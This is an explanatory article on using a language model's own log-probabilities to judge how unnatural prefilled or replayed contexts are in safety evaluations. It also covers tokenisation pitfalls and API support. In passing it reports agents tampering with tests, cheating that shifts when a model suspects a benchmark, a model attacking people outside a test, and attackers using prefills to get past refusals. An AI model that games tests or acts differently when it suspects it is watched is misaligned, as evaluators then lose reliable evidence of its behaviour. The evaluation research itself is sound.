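# Measuring how off-policy a forced context is with the model's own likelihoods

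## Forced contexts, likelihood and the basic terms

A forced context is text placed in a language model's own turns or reasoning that the model did not generate in that interaction. Evaluators, who test AI models for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, write this text themselves or copy it from another model's conversation, then watch what the model under test does next. The model assigns a probability to any text it receives, including the forced context. A very low probability means that the model would hardly ever have written those words. Evaluators would like to use this probability to judge how far the behaviour that follows is evidence of the model's natural behaviour.

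### How a model writes and scores text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, work through the string "So long and thanks for". Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, with "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. Suppose the draw falls on "all". With "all" in place, the most probable next token is "the", at 0.77. The textbook's example stops there, so take an invented figure of 0.60 for "fish" as the third token. The probability of all three in a row is the product, 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.60 = 0.203. Logarithms turn the product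 into a sum:

ln p(all the fish) = ln 0.44 + ln 0.77 + ln 0.60 = −0.82 − 0.26 − 0.51 = −1.59

In general, for a text y of n tokens that follows some earlier material x, the log-probability is

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Each token's log-probability depends on all the tokens before it, so the same sentence can have a high log-probability in one conversation and a low one in another.

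Totals also fall as texts get longer, whoever wrote them. A 30-token reply in which each token had a probability of one half has a total probability of about one in a billion. Almost any long reply is very improbable as an exact string, even for the model that produced it. A low total alone is therefore not evidence that the text came from somewhere else.

The calculation is the same whether or not the model picked the tokens. An evaluator can supply "all the fish", run the model over the whole string once, and read off the same three probabilities. Training also works this way. The model always sees the true preceding words, whatever it would have guessed, a practice Jurafsky and Martin call by its usual name, teacher forcing. For a forced context, the evaluator wants only the terms for the forced tokens, given what came before, and not those for the user's question. The *Perplexity* documentation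 for Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes two scorers, one that covers every token of the input and one that covers only a target stretch at the end.

### Kinds of forced context

A model receives a chat as one string, with markers that show where each turn begins. Anyone who controls the string can insert text into the model's turn that the model did not generate. The model has no separate record of what it generated, so it continues from the inserted text the same way it would continue from its own.

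The simplest forced context is the start of a reply. A forced context that supplies the start of a reply or of the reasoning is called a prefill. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models low-stakes questions, such as whether they would choose indie games or blockbuster games. When a model reliably chose indie games, the researchers gave it about the first 25 words of a reply praising blockbusters, cut off mid-sentence, and let the model finish. AI companies also test the effects of prefills. For example, Anthropic includes susceptibility to prefills among the alignment measures it reports for Claude Sonnet 5.

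A prefill can also supply the first few lines of the reasoning that many models write before they answer, and the model then continues from there. Some closed models do not accept text in their real reasoning channel, so Wang and colleagues opened an imitation thinking block inside the visible reply, which they concede is not equivalent. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) insert only one sentence of doubt or ethical concern partway through a model's reasoning and let the model write the rest.

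With a fabricated earlier turn, the evaluator writes a complete reply, attributes it to the model, and adds a new user message. In the games example, the invented reply favors blockbusters, and the user then asks for one final answer. Because the model starts a new turn instead of completing a half-finished sentence, it has more room to change its position without awkward phrasing.

The longest forced contexts are replays of earlier conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method OpenAI uses before launching a model. OpenAI takes de-identified conversations that users had with an earlier model, cuts each one after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. The earlier model wrote all the assistant turns before the cut.

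Replaying an agent run is harder, because the files the agent changed have to exist when the next model takes over. *MiRL* (2026), a training method for agents that work in a command-line terminal, handles this by rerunning every recorded command in a fresh environment. It discards the recording unless each command returns exactly the same output as the first time.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) instead started from a real transcript in which Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had tried to attack people outside the cybersecurity test it was taking. They condensed the transcript with the summarising step that long-running agents already use to save space, edited facts in the summary, and had Mythos 5 and several other models resume the task. A simulator without internet access responded to the models' commands.

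### Why evaluators use them

Evaluators force contexts mostly to reach rare states without waiting for them to occur. Suppose an agent begins to sabotage its user's project once in 10,000 runs, and an evaluator wants to know whether it carries on once it has begun. Collecting fifty natural beginnings would take around 500,000 runs. If the evaluator writes the beginning by hand or copies one, fifty runs are enough. *MiRL* relies on the same reasoning, because long agent runs vary so much that producing a particular misbehaviour from scratch takes a great deal of computing. For the worst behaviour, more runs may not help at all. Wang and colleagues note that it is difficult to get a current model to write a transcript of egregious misalignment, so tests of whether a model would continue one begin with a transcript from elsewhere.

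Researchers also force contexts for reasons other than rarity. Järviniemi and colleagues edit a single summary in many ways to find out which facts change the model's behavior, which requires keeping everything else the same. Williams and colleagues replay real conversations partly because artificial test prompts tend to look like tests, and models sometimes detect this and behave differently.

Models sometimes face forced contexts in real use. Attackers prefill replies to get past a model's refusals, and some safety protocols for untrusted models edit or replace the model's output while it works. An evaluator studying these cases need not worry that the text is unnatural, because the model will face such text in use. The unnaturalness becomes a problem when someone treats the result as evidence of how the model behaves when nobody alters its output.

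### On-policy and off-policy

Both terms come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. A language model's policy is its probability distribution over the next token. Write p for the distribution of the model under test and q for that of any other source:

on-policy: y is drawn from p(· | x); off-policy: y is drawn from q(· | x)

In the textbook's example, the model writes "that" 8 times in 100. An evaluator who types "that" every time is an off-policy source with q(that) = 1.

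The condition "given x" matters because a sentence the model wrote in one conversation is off-policy in a different one. Macar and colleagues' off-policy insertions include sentences from the same model's other runs, as well as handwritten sentences and sentences from other models. Sampling settings also matter, because text sampled at one temperature is slightly off-policy for the same model at another. The temperature is the number that divides the model's raw scores before they are turned into probabilities. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises the probability to 0.95.

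Definitions of "on-policy" differ. Macar and colleagues call an insertion on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it from the preceding reasoning. The stricter definition depends on origin, so a handwritten sentence is off-policy even if the model might well have written it word for word. Origin is easier to establish, since the evaluator knows where the text came from. But it gives only a yes or a no, and evaluators care about plausibility when deciding how much to trust a result. It makes sense to keep origin as the definition and treat plausibility as a matter of degree, using likelihood to measure it.

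A transcript can be both on-policy and off-policy, because the model always generates its own continuation but the context before it may be unlike what the model would write. *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes a replayed beginning as on-policy for the newly sampled response but off-policy for the stored history. When Mythos 5's summarised transcript was given to other companies' models, it was more off-policy for them than for Mythos 5.

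### Surprisal, perplexity, entropy and KL divergence

Surprisal is the log-probability with its sign turned round, so that larger numbers mean less expected text:

surprisal of a token = −ln p(token | what precedes it)

With natural logarithms, the unit of surprisal is the nat. In the example, "all" has a surprisal of 0.82 nats and "that" has 2.53. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and one with probability 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9. The surprisal of a text is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, so "all the fish" comes to 1.59 nats.

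Because the sum grows with length, comparing a short prefill with a long one calls for an average. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal per token:

perplexity = exp(total surprisal ÷ number of tokens) = exp(1.59 ÷ 3) = 1.70

It means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 1.7 equally likely tokens at each step.

Whether a surprisal is high depends on how much the model expected. After "The capital of France is" there is one obvious continuation, while a story can open in thousands of ways, and a model's own openings will have a fairly high surprisal. Entropy supplies the baseline. It is the surprisal the model expects, on average, of its own next token:

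H(p) = −Σ p(token) ln p(token)

For the four words "all", "the", "your" and "that", the expected surprisal is 0.44 × 0.82 + 0.33 × 1.11 + 0.15 × 1.90 + 0.08 × 2.53 = 1.21 nats. A forced token with a surprisal of about 1.2 nats would be unremarkable at that point.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two whole distributions. It is the average extra surprisal that one source's text causes the model, beyond that source's own entropy:

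D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(token) ln [q(token) ÷ p(token)]

Suppose a second writer uses the same four words with the probabilities in reverse order: "that" at 0.44, "your" at 0.33, "the" at 0.15 and "all" at 0.08. The model's average surprisal on this writer's tokens is 1.97 nats. The writer's own entropy is 1.21 nats, so the divergence is 0.76 nats. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

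A third writer, who always writes "all", shows why the writer's entropy is subtracted from the average surprisal. This writer's average surprisal is 0.82 nats, below the 1.21 average for the model's own sampled text, so judged by surprisal alone, the writer would seem more natural than the model itself. But the writer's entropy is zero, so the divergence is the full 0.82 nats. Swapping the two distributions makes the divergence infinite, because the model sometimes writes words that this writer never would.

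KL divergence depends on the source's probabilities as well as the model's. The evaluator can estimate it when the forced context came from another model whose probabilities are available. If a researcher typed the context by hand, its source distribution is unknown, so the evaluator can measure only the surprisal of that one text.

### The worry and the hope

A model's behaviour after text it would hardly ever write may be poor evidence of what it does unprompted. *Thought Branches* suggests that artificial text can shift the model away from the contexts it normally works in, and can trigger error correction, in which the model notices that something is off and corrects for it. Wang and colleagues add that a model may recognise the text as foreign and act on that. A model that would have gone on misbehaving after its own first step might then behave well after a planted one, and its developers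 would think it safer than it is. A planted beginning can also lead the model into conduct it would never have started, which makes it look less safe than it is. In both cases, the forced rate, at which the behaviour follows the forced text, can differ greatly from the natural rate, at which it occurs when the model writes its own context. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes the more general point that when the texts in a test come from a different distribution than the model's own, the risk measured in the test can differ from the risk in deployment.

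An improbable context can still matter, because a kind of context that occurs once in a million conversations will occur about a thousand times in a billion. The exact wording of a forced context will almost certainly never recur, so the evaluator needs to know whether the model would ever write something with the same meaning.

A model's own likelihoods might show when a forced context is too far off-policy. Computing them takes one pass over the text and needs no human judge. Research on training already uses them. *InT* (2026) uses likelihood under the original model to rank how far off-policy different kinds of reasoning text are, and *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) uses perplexity to measure, text by text, how far a model's distribution has shifted. Those researchers want to know how training on a text will affect a model. An evaluator needs to know whether an unlikely text makes the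 behaviour after it a poor guide. Low likelihood alone doesn't show this, because a planted sentence can be unlikely merely because it uses a semicolon where the model would have used a dash.

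## Defining natural behaviour and the gap to be measured

*A Framework for Eval Awareness*, a LessWrong post, proposes that an evaluation should elicit the same behaviour the model would show in deployment. Forced text may prevent this by changing what the model does, compared with a run in which it writes all its own turns. The task may also differ from real use, in which case even a run without forced text would be a poor guide to deployment. The gap between the forced rate and the natural rate measures only the effect of the forced text. Measuring the effect of differences between the task and real use requires a separate comparison with deployment.

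### The two rates

Fix a task, the sampling settings and the behaviour to count. Let z stand for whatever fills the model's turn up to the point where the evaluator starts watching, and let r(z) be the rate at which the behaviour follows when the model continues from z. As before, p is the model's distribution over such texts and q is the distribution of the source that supplies the forced text. Then

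natural rate = Σ p(z) r(z)

forced rate = Σ q(z) r(z)

gap = forced rate − natural rate = Σ [q(z) − p(z)] r(z)

A hypothetical coding agent whose tests keep failing writes a short plan before it acts. For simplicity, every plan falls into one of two contexts, "repair", where it plans to fix the code, or "tamper", where it plans to edit the tests until they pass. The agent writes a tampering plan once in 1,000 runs and then carries it out 60% of the time. After a repair plan, it still edits the tests 0.2% of the time.

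natural rate = 0.999 × 0.002 + 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0026

An evaluator who plants the tampering plan in every run gets a forced rate of 0.6, so the gap is about 60 percentage points. This 60% is exactly the rate of tampering after a tampering plan, but it overstates the agent's general rate by a factor of about 230. Roughly three quarters of the natural tampering follows a repair plan, so an evaluator who studies only planted tampering plans also misses the more common route to tampering.

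With two contexts and a little rearranging, the gap becomes a product:

gap = [q(tamper) − p(tamper)] × [r(tamper) − r(repair)] = 0.999 × 0.598 = 0.597

The model's likelihoods supply p(tamper). They do not supply the difference in r. To see how much that matters, keep p(tamper) at 0.001, a surprisal of 6.9 nats, and change only what the agent does after the tampering plan:

| r(tamper) | Natural rate | Forced rate | Gap (percentage points) |
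|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.26% | 60% | +59.7 |
| 0.2% | 0.20% | 0.2% | 0 |
| 0% | 0.20% | 0% | −0.2 |

The score is the same in all three rows. A low p(z) means that the context is rare, and by itself gives no information about r(z). Rare contexts might still tend to produce odd behaviour in real models, but only experiments could show this.

### Whether it matters who wrote the tokens

Both sums use the same r(z), which assumes that the model behaves the same way after z whether it wrote z or received it. This is true by construction for a plain autoregressive model, because it predicts each token only from the tokens before it, and those tokens don't show whether z was sampled from the model or typed by a person. For example, if the model would write "all the fish" in one run out of five, its continuations in those runs have the same distribution as its continuations when an evaluator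 forces the phrase.

A model can still disown a planted sentence, but it would do so with the same probability if it had sampled that sentence itself. When Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether someone had inserted text into its turns, it never disowned an untampered turn. By the same-tokens argument, this doesn't require any memory of authorship, because the model's ordinary writing seldom contains the kind of text it disowns.

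In practice the tokens often differ, and hidden reasoning is the most serious case. Suppose the agent's tampering plan normally follows private reasoning that the user only wants to see the tests pass. If the evaluator replays the plan without that reasoning, the agent sees the plan but not the motive for it. If h is the reasoning, the natural rate after the plan is an average over the reasoning that could have led to it, Σ p(h | x, z) r(h, z), while the forced run measures r with h missing, and the two can differ a good deal. If the deployed system also deletes old reasoning before each new turn, the natural context lacks it too, and the problem goes away for earlier turns. Wang and colleagues turned reasoning off when they planted the start of a reply or a whole earlier turn, so the rates they report for those tests describe the models without reasoning.

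Tokenisation can make a prefill differ from what the model would have written, even when the text looks the same on screen. Many tokenisers store a word together with the space before it. If a prefill ends in a space, the model must continue with "fish" alone, when it would normally have written the space and word as one token. The chat template, which adds the markers around each turn, causes similar mismatches. In one of Wang and colleagues' pipelines, the evaluation software Inspect added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them, and the tags were visible only in the raw requests. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason to think a message was not its own, and removing them substantially changed how often models denied writing the text.

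The same model can assign different probabilities to the same tokens when it runs on different software. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes these differences to number formats and to how each program computes attention. They are largest in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks are used, and in the paper's illustration a token has a probability of 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in another. An evaluator who compares forced and natural runs should therefore use the same serving software for both.

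### Unlikely wording of a state that matters

Even if the evaluator avoids all of these problems, the forced run gives the correct r(z) for only one exact string, and the agent could express a plan to tamper in a vast number of ways.

The wording can affect what comes next, because a model's predictions depend on clues in the context about who is writing and why. A clumsy plan in someone else's voice may trigger the error correction or the suspicion already mentioned. The model may also have had little training on such text in its own turns, which makes its behaviour harder to predict. This is consistent with the same-tokens argument, because the agent would respond to the clumsy plan in the same way if it had written the plan itself, although it would almost never write one like it.

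Let Z be the set of all tampering plans. Suppose the agent carries out 60% of those it writes in its own words but only 20% of those an evaluator writes by hand. The gap then has two parts:

forced − natural = (forced − own-words rate) + (own-words rate − natural)

0.20 − 0.0026 = (0.20 − 0.60) + (0.60 − 0.0026) = −0.40 + 0.597

The evaluator wanted to measure the 59.7-point effect of putting the agent into a rare state. The wording adds an error of −40 points, which makes the agent look much safer than it is. The two sum to a gap of about 20 points, so neither can be read from the gap alone. Separating them requires some tampering plans in the agent's own words, which are hard to collect.

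### Three different questions

An evaluator who asks whether a forced result is natural may mean one of three things, and the answers can differ for the same text.

One is how often the state arises, p(Z). The likelihood of a single forced string is a poor substitute, because p(Z) is the total probability of all the strings that express the plan. A million strings expressing the tampering plan, each with a probability of one in a billion, would together give the agent's figure of one in 1,000. An evaluator cannot estimate p(Z) from forced runs, but once p(Z) is known, they can use those runs to estimate natural rates.

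Another question is what the model does once it is in the situation the context sets up. Most tests with forced contexts are meant to answer this question, and the relevant figure for them is the own-words rate of 60%. Deployment simulation, the replay method of Williams and colleagues, addresses a variant of the same question.

The third is whether the model treats the text as foreign. Wang and colleagues measured this in two ways. For detection, they asked the model afterwards whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text. For resistance, they checked whether its final position departed from the planted one. If recognition drove resistance, the two should rise and fall together, but their correlation was only 0.08 across models, kinds of tampering and directions of the planted argument. When the start of its reply was planted, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged the text but still went along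 with it in 28% of trials, and resisted without flagging anything in 12%. When an earlier turn was planted, the figures were 4% and 28%.

These results make a "not me" answer weak evidence that a test has failed. A model can recognise a planted text and still carry on from it, whereas resistance changes the behaviour that the evaluator counts. The question about authorship may also prompt a suspicion that played no part in the continuation. Resistance is ambiguous too, because a model that firmly prefers indie games may return to that preference regardless of who it thinks wrote the praise of blockbusters. In every model Wang and colleagues tested, the odds of resistance were at least six times higher when the planted text argued against the model's preference than when it argued for it.

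### How large the gap can be

If p and q are close, the gap has to be small, whatever the behaviour. The usual measure of closeness for this purpose is total variation distance:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|

The total variation distance between p and q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no text in common.

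The bound follows in a few steps. Divide the contexts into those that the source favours, where q(z) > p(z), and the rest. Both distributions sum to 1, so the source's total excess on its favoured contexts equals its total shortfall on the others, and each of these totals is TV(p, q). Now write the gap as

gap = Σ over favoured contexts [q(z) − p(z)] r(z) − Σ over the rest [p(z) − q(z)] r(z)

Because r(z) lies between 0 and 1, each sum lies between 0 and TV(p, q). Their difference therefore lies between −TV(p, q) and +TV(p, q):

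|forced rate − natural rate| ≤ TV(p, q)

If any loss between 0 and L replaces r(z), the limit is L × TV(p, q). *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* applies the same idea to complete responses. It defines on-policy risk as the average loss over responses the model generates and off-policy risk as the average loss over a fixed collection of responses, with the same prompts in both. The paper's limit of 2L × TV(p, q) is correct but twice as large as necessary, because its proof allows for losses as low as −L and a rate of misbehaviour cannot be negative.

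For a single planted text z*, the total variation distance is 1 − p(z*). With "all the fish" that is 1 − 0.203 = 0.797, so the forced rate could be up to 80 points away from the natural one. For a 30-token reply in which each token had a probability of one half, the distance is 0.999999999, even if the model wrote that reply itself in an earlier run. At any realistic length, the bound is too close to 1 to distinguish a typical text from a bizarre one.

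It does better when the source is a whole distribution close to the model's own, such as a slightly earlier version of the model. Pinsker's inequality then gives a limit in terms of KL divergence, which is easier to estimate from log-probabilities:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(D(q ‖ p) ÷ 2)

The writer who used the model's four words with the probabilities reversed had a divergence of 0.76 nats. Pinsker's inequality therefore limits the total variation distance to about 0.6, and the true distance is 0.54. Once the divergence passes 2 nats, the limit is uninformative because it exceeds 1, the largest possible distance between any two distributions.

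The divergence of a whole text is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so long texts quickly reach 2 nats, where the bound on total variation becomes uninformative. This takes 20 tokens at 0.1 nats per token and 200 at 0.01. Working with total variation directly has the same problem. A lemma in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the total variation for a whole text by the sum of the expected total variations at each token, so an average of 0.01 per token reaches 1 after 100 tokens. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−D)), always stays below 1, but at 10 nats its bound is 0.99998.

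Researchers who train models face a harsher version of the same problem. Li and colleagues study the error that arises when the program generating the training text differs slightly from the model being trained. For 4,096 tokens and a divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at each, the classical limit on that error is 1,677, when the highest possible reward is 1. Their own best limits are 8.2, or 4.1 with extra information about total variation, and both are still too large to be informative. The classical limit grows with the square of the length, while the evaluator's limit grows only with the square root and is 0.45 for the same figures. But two different models will rarely agree to within 0.0001 nats per token.

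The gap can be small even when the bound is empty, because the bound covers the worst behaviour anyone could choose to count, such as using a semicolon, which might occur only in texts the source favours. Knowing more about the behaviour can tighten the bound in two ways. If r(z) always lies between a lowest and a highest value, the gap is at most the difference between those values times TV(p, q), because subtracting a constant from every r(z) leaves the gap unchanged. If r depends only on the decision a text expresses and not on its wording, the evaluator can group the texts by decision and measure the distance between the models over decisions. Suppose one model refuses a request 90% of the time and another 85%, in entirely different words. Their distance is 1 over exact texts but 0.05 over the decision to refuse. The gap in whatever behaviour follows is then at most 5 percentage points,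 provided the wording has no effect.

### When the evaluation itself changes behaviour

Everything above compares forced and natural runs of the same task. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which OpenAI published on 3 November, compares evaluations with real use. Its evaluations are long agent tasks in which the model comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. The study compares each model's success rate on these tasks with its rate on production decisions that depend on a comparable distinction. All six models did worse in the evaluations.

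This is the opposite of the usual concern that models behave better when they suspect a test. Hsu and Arnesen link the gap to how the models interpreted the evaluation's objective, and the gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong one. This is a correlation, and the production decisions may also have been easier in ways the matching did not control for. Their intervention is stronger evidence. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

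*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports similar evidence for a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, on the safety dataset FORTRESS. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when its reasoning treated the request as a test of its boundaries.

The direction can also reverse. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illicit shortcut, in a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The line revealed both that this was a test and what it measured, so the drop is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's result.

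A forced context can give the same kind of hint. A planted plan to tamper with the tests may lead an agent to guess that someone is checking its honesty, while a planted plan to finish quickly may suggest a test of speed. Two such plans could have equal surprisal and still push the agent's behaviour in opposite directions. Where evaluation and production already differ, an evaluator could match the forced rate exactly to the natural rate in the test and still have the wrong rate for deployment.

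## Obtaining the model's log-probabilities for the forced text

An evaluator has to score the exact string that the model received in the test, because a missing system prompt or a stray marker can change the score more than the forced text does. The calculation is quick, so most of the work is rebuilding the string.

### The procedure

1. Put the system prompt, tool descriptions and messages through the model's chat template, with the same software as in the test, and convert the whole string to tokens at once.
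2. Note the positions of the first and last forced tokens. A replayed conversation has one such span for each of the model's turns.
3. Run the model once over the whole sequence.
4. Keep the log-probabilities of the forced tokens and discard the others.

An off-by-one error is easy to make in the last step, because the model's output at each token is its prediction for the next token. Suppose 400 tokens come before "all the fish". Counting from zero, "all" is token 400, so its log-probability comes from the output at token 399. Reading the outputs at tokens 400 to 402 would leave out "all" and include the token after "fish".

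The evaluator should save the full list of values, because whether to take their mean, sum or minimum is a separate choice.

### What the tools score

vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, returns these values when a request sets `prompt_logprobs`. Setting it to −1 returns the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position, which an evaluator needs in order to compute the entropy there. A second option, `prompt_logprob_start`, skips the early positions. In the example above, a value of 399 makes the output begin with the prediction for "all". vLLM can also emit a prescribed list of tokens as if it had sampled them, while computing their real log-probabilities. It offers this for debugging and training research, but an evaluator can use it to cross-check a score. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* describes a similar prompt option in NVIDIA's serving software.

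Inspect's two scorers rely on vLLM's values. The full-input scorer, `perplexity()`, suits plain-text benchmarks better than forced contexts. The target scorer, `target_perplexity()`, needs the forced text to come last, so the evaluator should cut the conversation where that text ends. The cut doesn't change the forced text's log-probabilities, because later tokens cannot affect the probabilities of earlier ones. The target scorer takes the number of tokens from an argument or from the sample's metadata, or counts them by tokenising a target text stored in the metadata. If none of these is available, it scores only the last token, even if the forced turn is 300 tokens long.

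UK AISI recommends that both scorers send the model raw text without a chat template, because role markers would distort a plain-text benchmark. A forced chat turn should include those markers, so the evaluator has to write them into the raw text. Streaming has to be off, because otherwise vLLM returns no log-probabilities for the prompt.

### Errors and how they show

You can catch most mistakes by having the model write a reply, saving its tokens with the log-probabilities that the software reports for them, and then scoring the same tokens as forced text. The two lists of log-probabilities should match apart from small rounding differences, and the place where they diverge usually points to the cause.

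If the score includes the user's text by mistake, the second list is too long. This error hides differences between forced texts. For example, if a 300-token user message with a mean surprisal of 3 nats precedes a 25-token forced reply, a reply with a mean of 1 nat gives a combined mean of 2.85 nats, and a very strange reply with a mean of 5 nats gives 3.15 nats.

If the evaluator tokenises the context and the forced text separately and joins the results, or cuts a prefill in the middle of a word, the text at the boundary can be split into unusual tokens. This gives the first or last forced token a misleadingly low log-probability. Turn markers usually prevent this at the start of a turn, so the risk is greatest for a sentence inserted partway through the model's reasoning. Tokenising the whole string at once avoids most of these errors. For text that the model itself wrote, reusing the original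 tokens is safer still, because models occasionally split a word differently from the tokeniser.

The score excludes the special tokens that open a turn, because the software inserts them, but includes the token that ends a complete turn, because the model generates it. This end-of-turn token should not follow a prefill, but chat templates often add it automatically. It then has a very high surprisal, because it comes mid-sentence, and the model starts a new reply instead of continuing the prefill.

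A missing system prompt raises the surprisal of whatever the prompt would have explained, such as tool names or a required format. Some templates cause the opposite mistake by inserting a default system prompt or today's date.

Removing the reasoning from earlier turns raises the surprisal of any text that the reasoning had determined. If a model works out in its reasoning that a door code is 4172 and then states it, the digits have almost no surprisal. With the reasoning removed, they have about 9.2 nats, the natural logarithm of the 10,000 possible codes. Chat templates often delete old reasoning, and providers sometimes do too. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, newer Claude models can use reasoning only from certain other models, and some of it only within the account that produced it. The interface drops the rest without an error, though the response can list what was dropped.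 If a forced reply never had any reasoning behind it, an evaluator with an open model can sample several chains of reasoning, score the reply after each, and average the probabilities (not their logarithms).

The comparison of the two lists can miss a wrong temperature, since both may come from the same raw output. In *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text*, a thread on vLLM's forum, an answer explains that vLLM computes log-probabilities before it applies the temperature. The values therefore describe temperature 1, whatever the request asks for. 22quinn (2025), a vLLM contributor, wrote a mode that reports them after the temperature and after the filters that remove unlikely tokens, so the server's setting needs checking. With those filters on, a forced token can have a probability of zero and an infinite surprisal. An evaluator who has the raw values for the whole vocabulary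 can convert them to any temperature T:

log p_T(y) = log p(y) ÷ T − log Σ p(v)^(1/T)

Here v runs over the vocabulary. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "that" in the textbook's example falls from 0.08 to about 0.02, and its surprisal rises from 2.5 to about 3.9 nats.

Numerical precision limits how closely the lists can agree. Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets (2026), in *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference*, compared a small Qwen model with an accelerated version that would write identical text under exact arithmetic. Both always picked the most probable token. On 1,190 prompts, their outputs matched 45% of the time in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, 87% in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps, and 100% in the 32-bit format FP32. Mismatches were more common in text with high perplexity. In BF16, outputs matched on 11% of prompts for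 English poems and 88% for English grammar corrections.

These figures overstate the problem for scoring, because during generation a tiny error can swap two nearly tied tokens and change the text that follows, whereas the tokens of a forced text are fixed. Rounding can still affect the scores, however. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding a raw score in that range can shift it by up to 0.06 nats. Scoring the same text several times with different batch sizes gives an idea of the noise on a particular server.

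### The hidden tags in GPT-5.2's messages

The hidden tags that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-5.2's messages came from an identifier that OpenAI's server gives each message. Inspect stored the identifier in an internal field beside the text and kept the field when it saved and reloaded the log. On some routes to other models, which flatten each turn to plain text, Inspect encoded the field as a string of letters and digits and added it to the end of the assistant's turn, inside a content-internal tag. Wang and colleagues confirmed the cause by examining the raw requests and consulting Inspect's lead developer.

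Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing one tagged message, answering, "I would not insert hidden tracking data into my responses to users." On ordinary chat logs, its attribution rate was 34% with the tags and 10% without them, in about 100 conversations each. The paper doesn't specify whether this rate counts "me" or "not me" answers, but in either case the 24-point difference is far more than chance would explain. On coding-agent runs, the rate was lower with the tags (43%) than without them (51%), but that difference is four runs out of 47 and could easily be chance. On a third set, made up of harmless agent tasks, the rate was almost the same with and without the tags.

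A likelihood score computed from the text in Inspect's transcript viewer would have missed the tags, because the viewer did not display them. A score computed from the raw request would have shown a jump in surprisal at the end of every tagged turn, because no model can predict random characters. Fifty random hexadecimal digits have a total surprisal of at least 50 × ln 16 ≈ 139 nats on average. An evaluator who sees such a jump should check for stray markup before concluding that the text is off-policy.

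### What commercial interfaces allow in late 2026

Outside evaluators cannot get exact log-probabilities for Anthropic's models. *Create a Message*, the reference for Anthropic's main interface, lists no option for them. Anthropic also accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists the log-probability setting as ignored and the response field as always empty. A script that requests the values gets no error. This route also moves all system messages to the top of the conversation, so the model receives a different string from what the evaluator wrote.

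Anthropic's *Claude API errors* states that Claude 4.6 and later models, and Claude Mythos Preview, don't accept prefills either, and return an error if the request ends with a partial assistant message. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms this for the newest models. An evaluator can still fabricate an earlier turn, but cannot attach invented reasoning to it.

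Editing a real conversation has also become harder. *Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic help article on measures against copying the company's models, says the interface now checks whether anything before a block of reasoning has changed. If so, the request fails unless the developer agrees to drop the reasoning. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on several slightly older models.

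OpenAI's Completions interface took a raw string and, for some models, could return log-probabilities for the string itself. OpenAI labelled it "legacy" in 2023 and planned no new models for it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* later gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, babbage-002 and davinci-002, and OpenAI's November list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes them.

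OpenAI's newer interfaces provide log-probabilities for text the model generates. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user posts a working request to GPT-4.1 nano for the 20 most probable tokens at each step. Current models may not accept the same request, so an evaluator would need to check. FuriosaAI's *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs*, which documents the chip maker's own server, describes log-probabilities for generated tokens as standard in OpenAI-style interfaces and those for prompt tokens as a vLLM extension. OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models, and its *ChatTokenLogprobs* covers only the completion. For Google's Gemini, an undated forum reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* reports that the OpenAI-style route returns no log-probabilities, but the reply does not cover Google's own interface.

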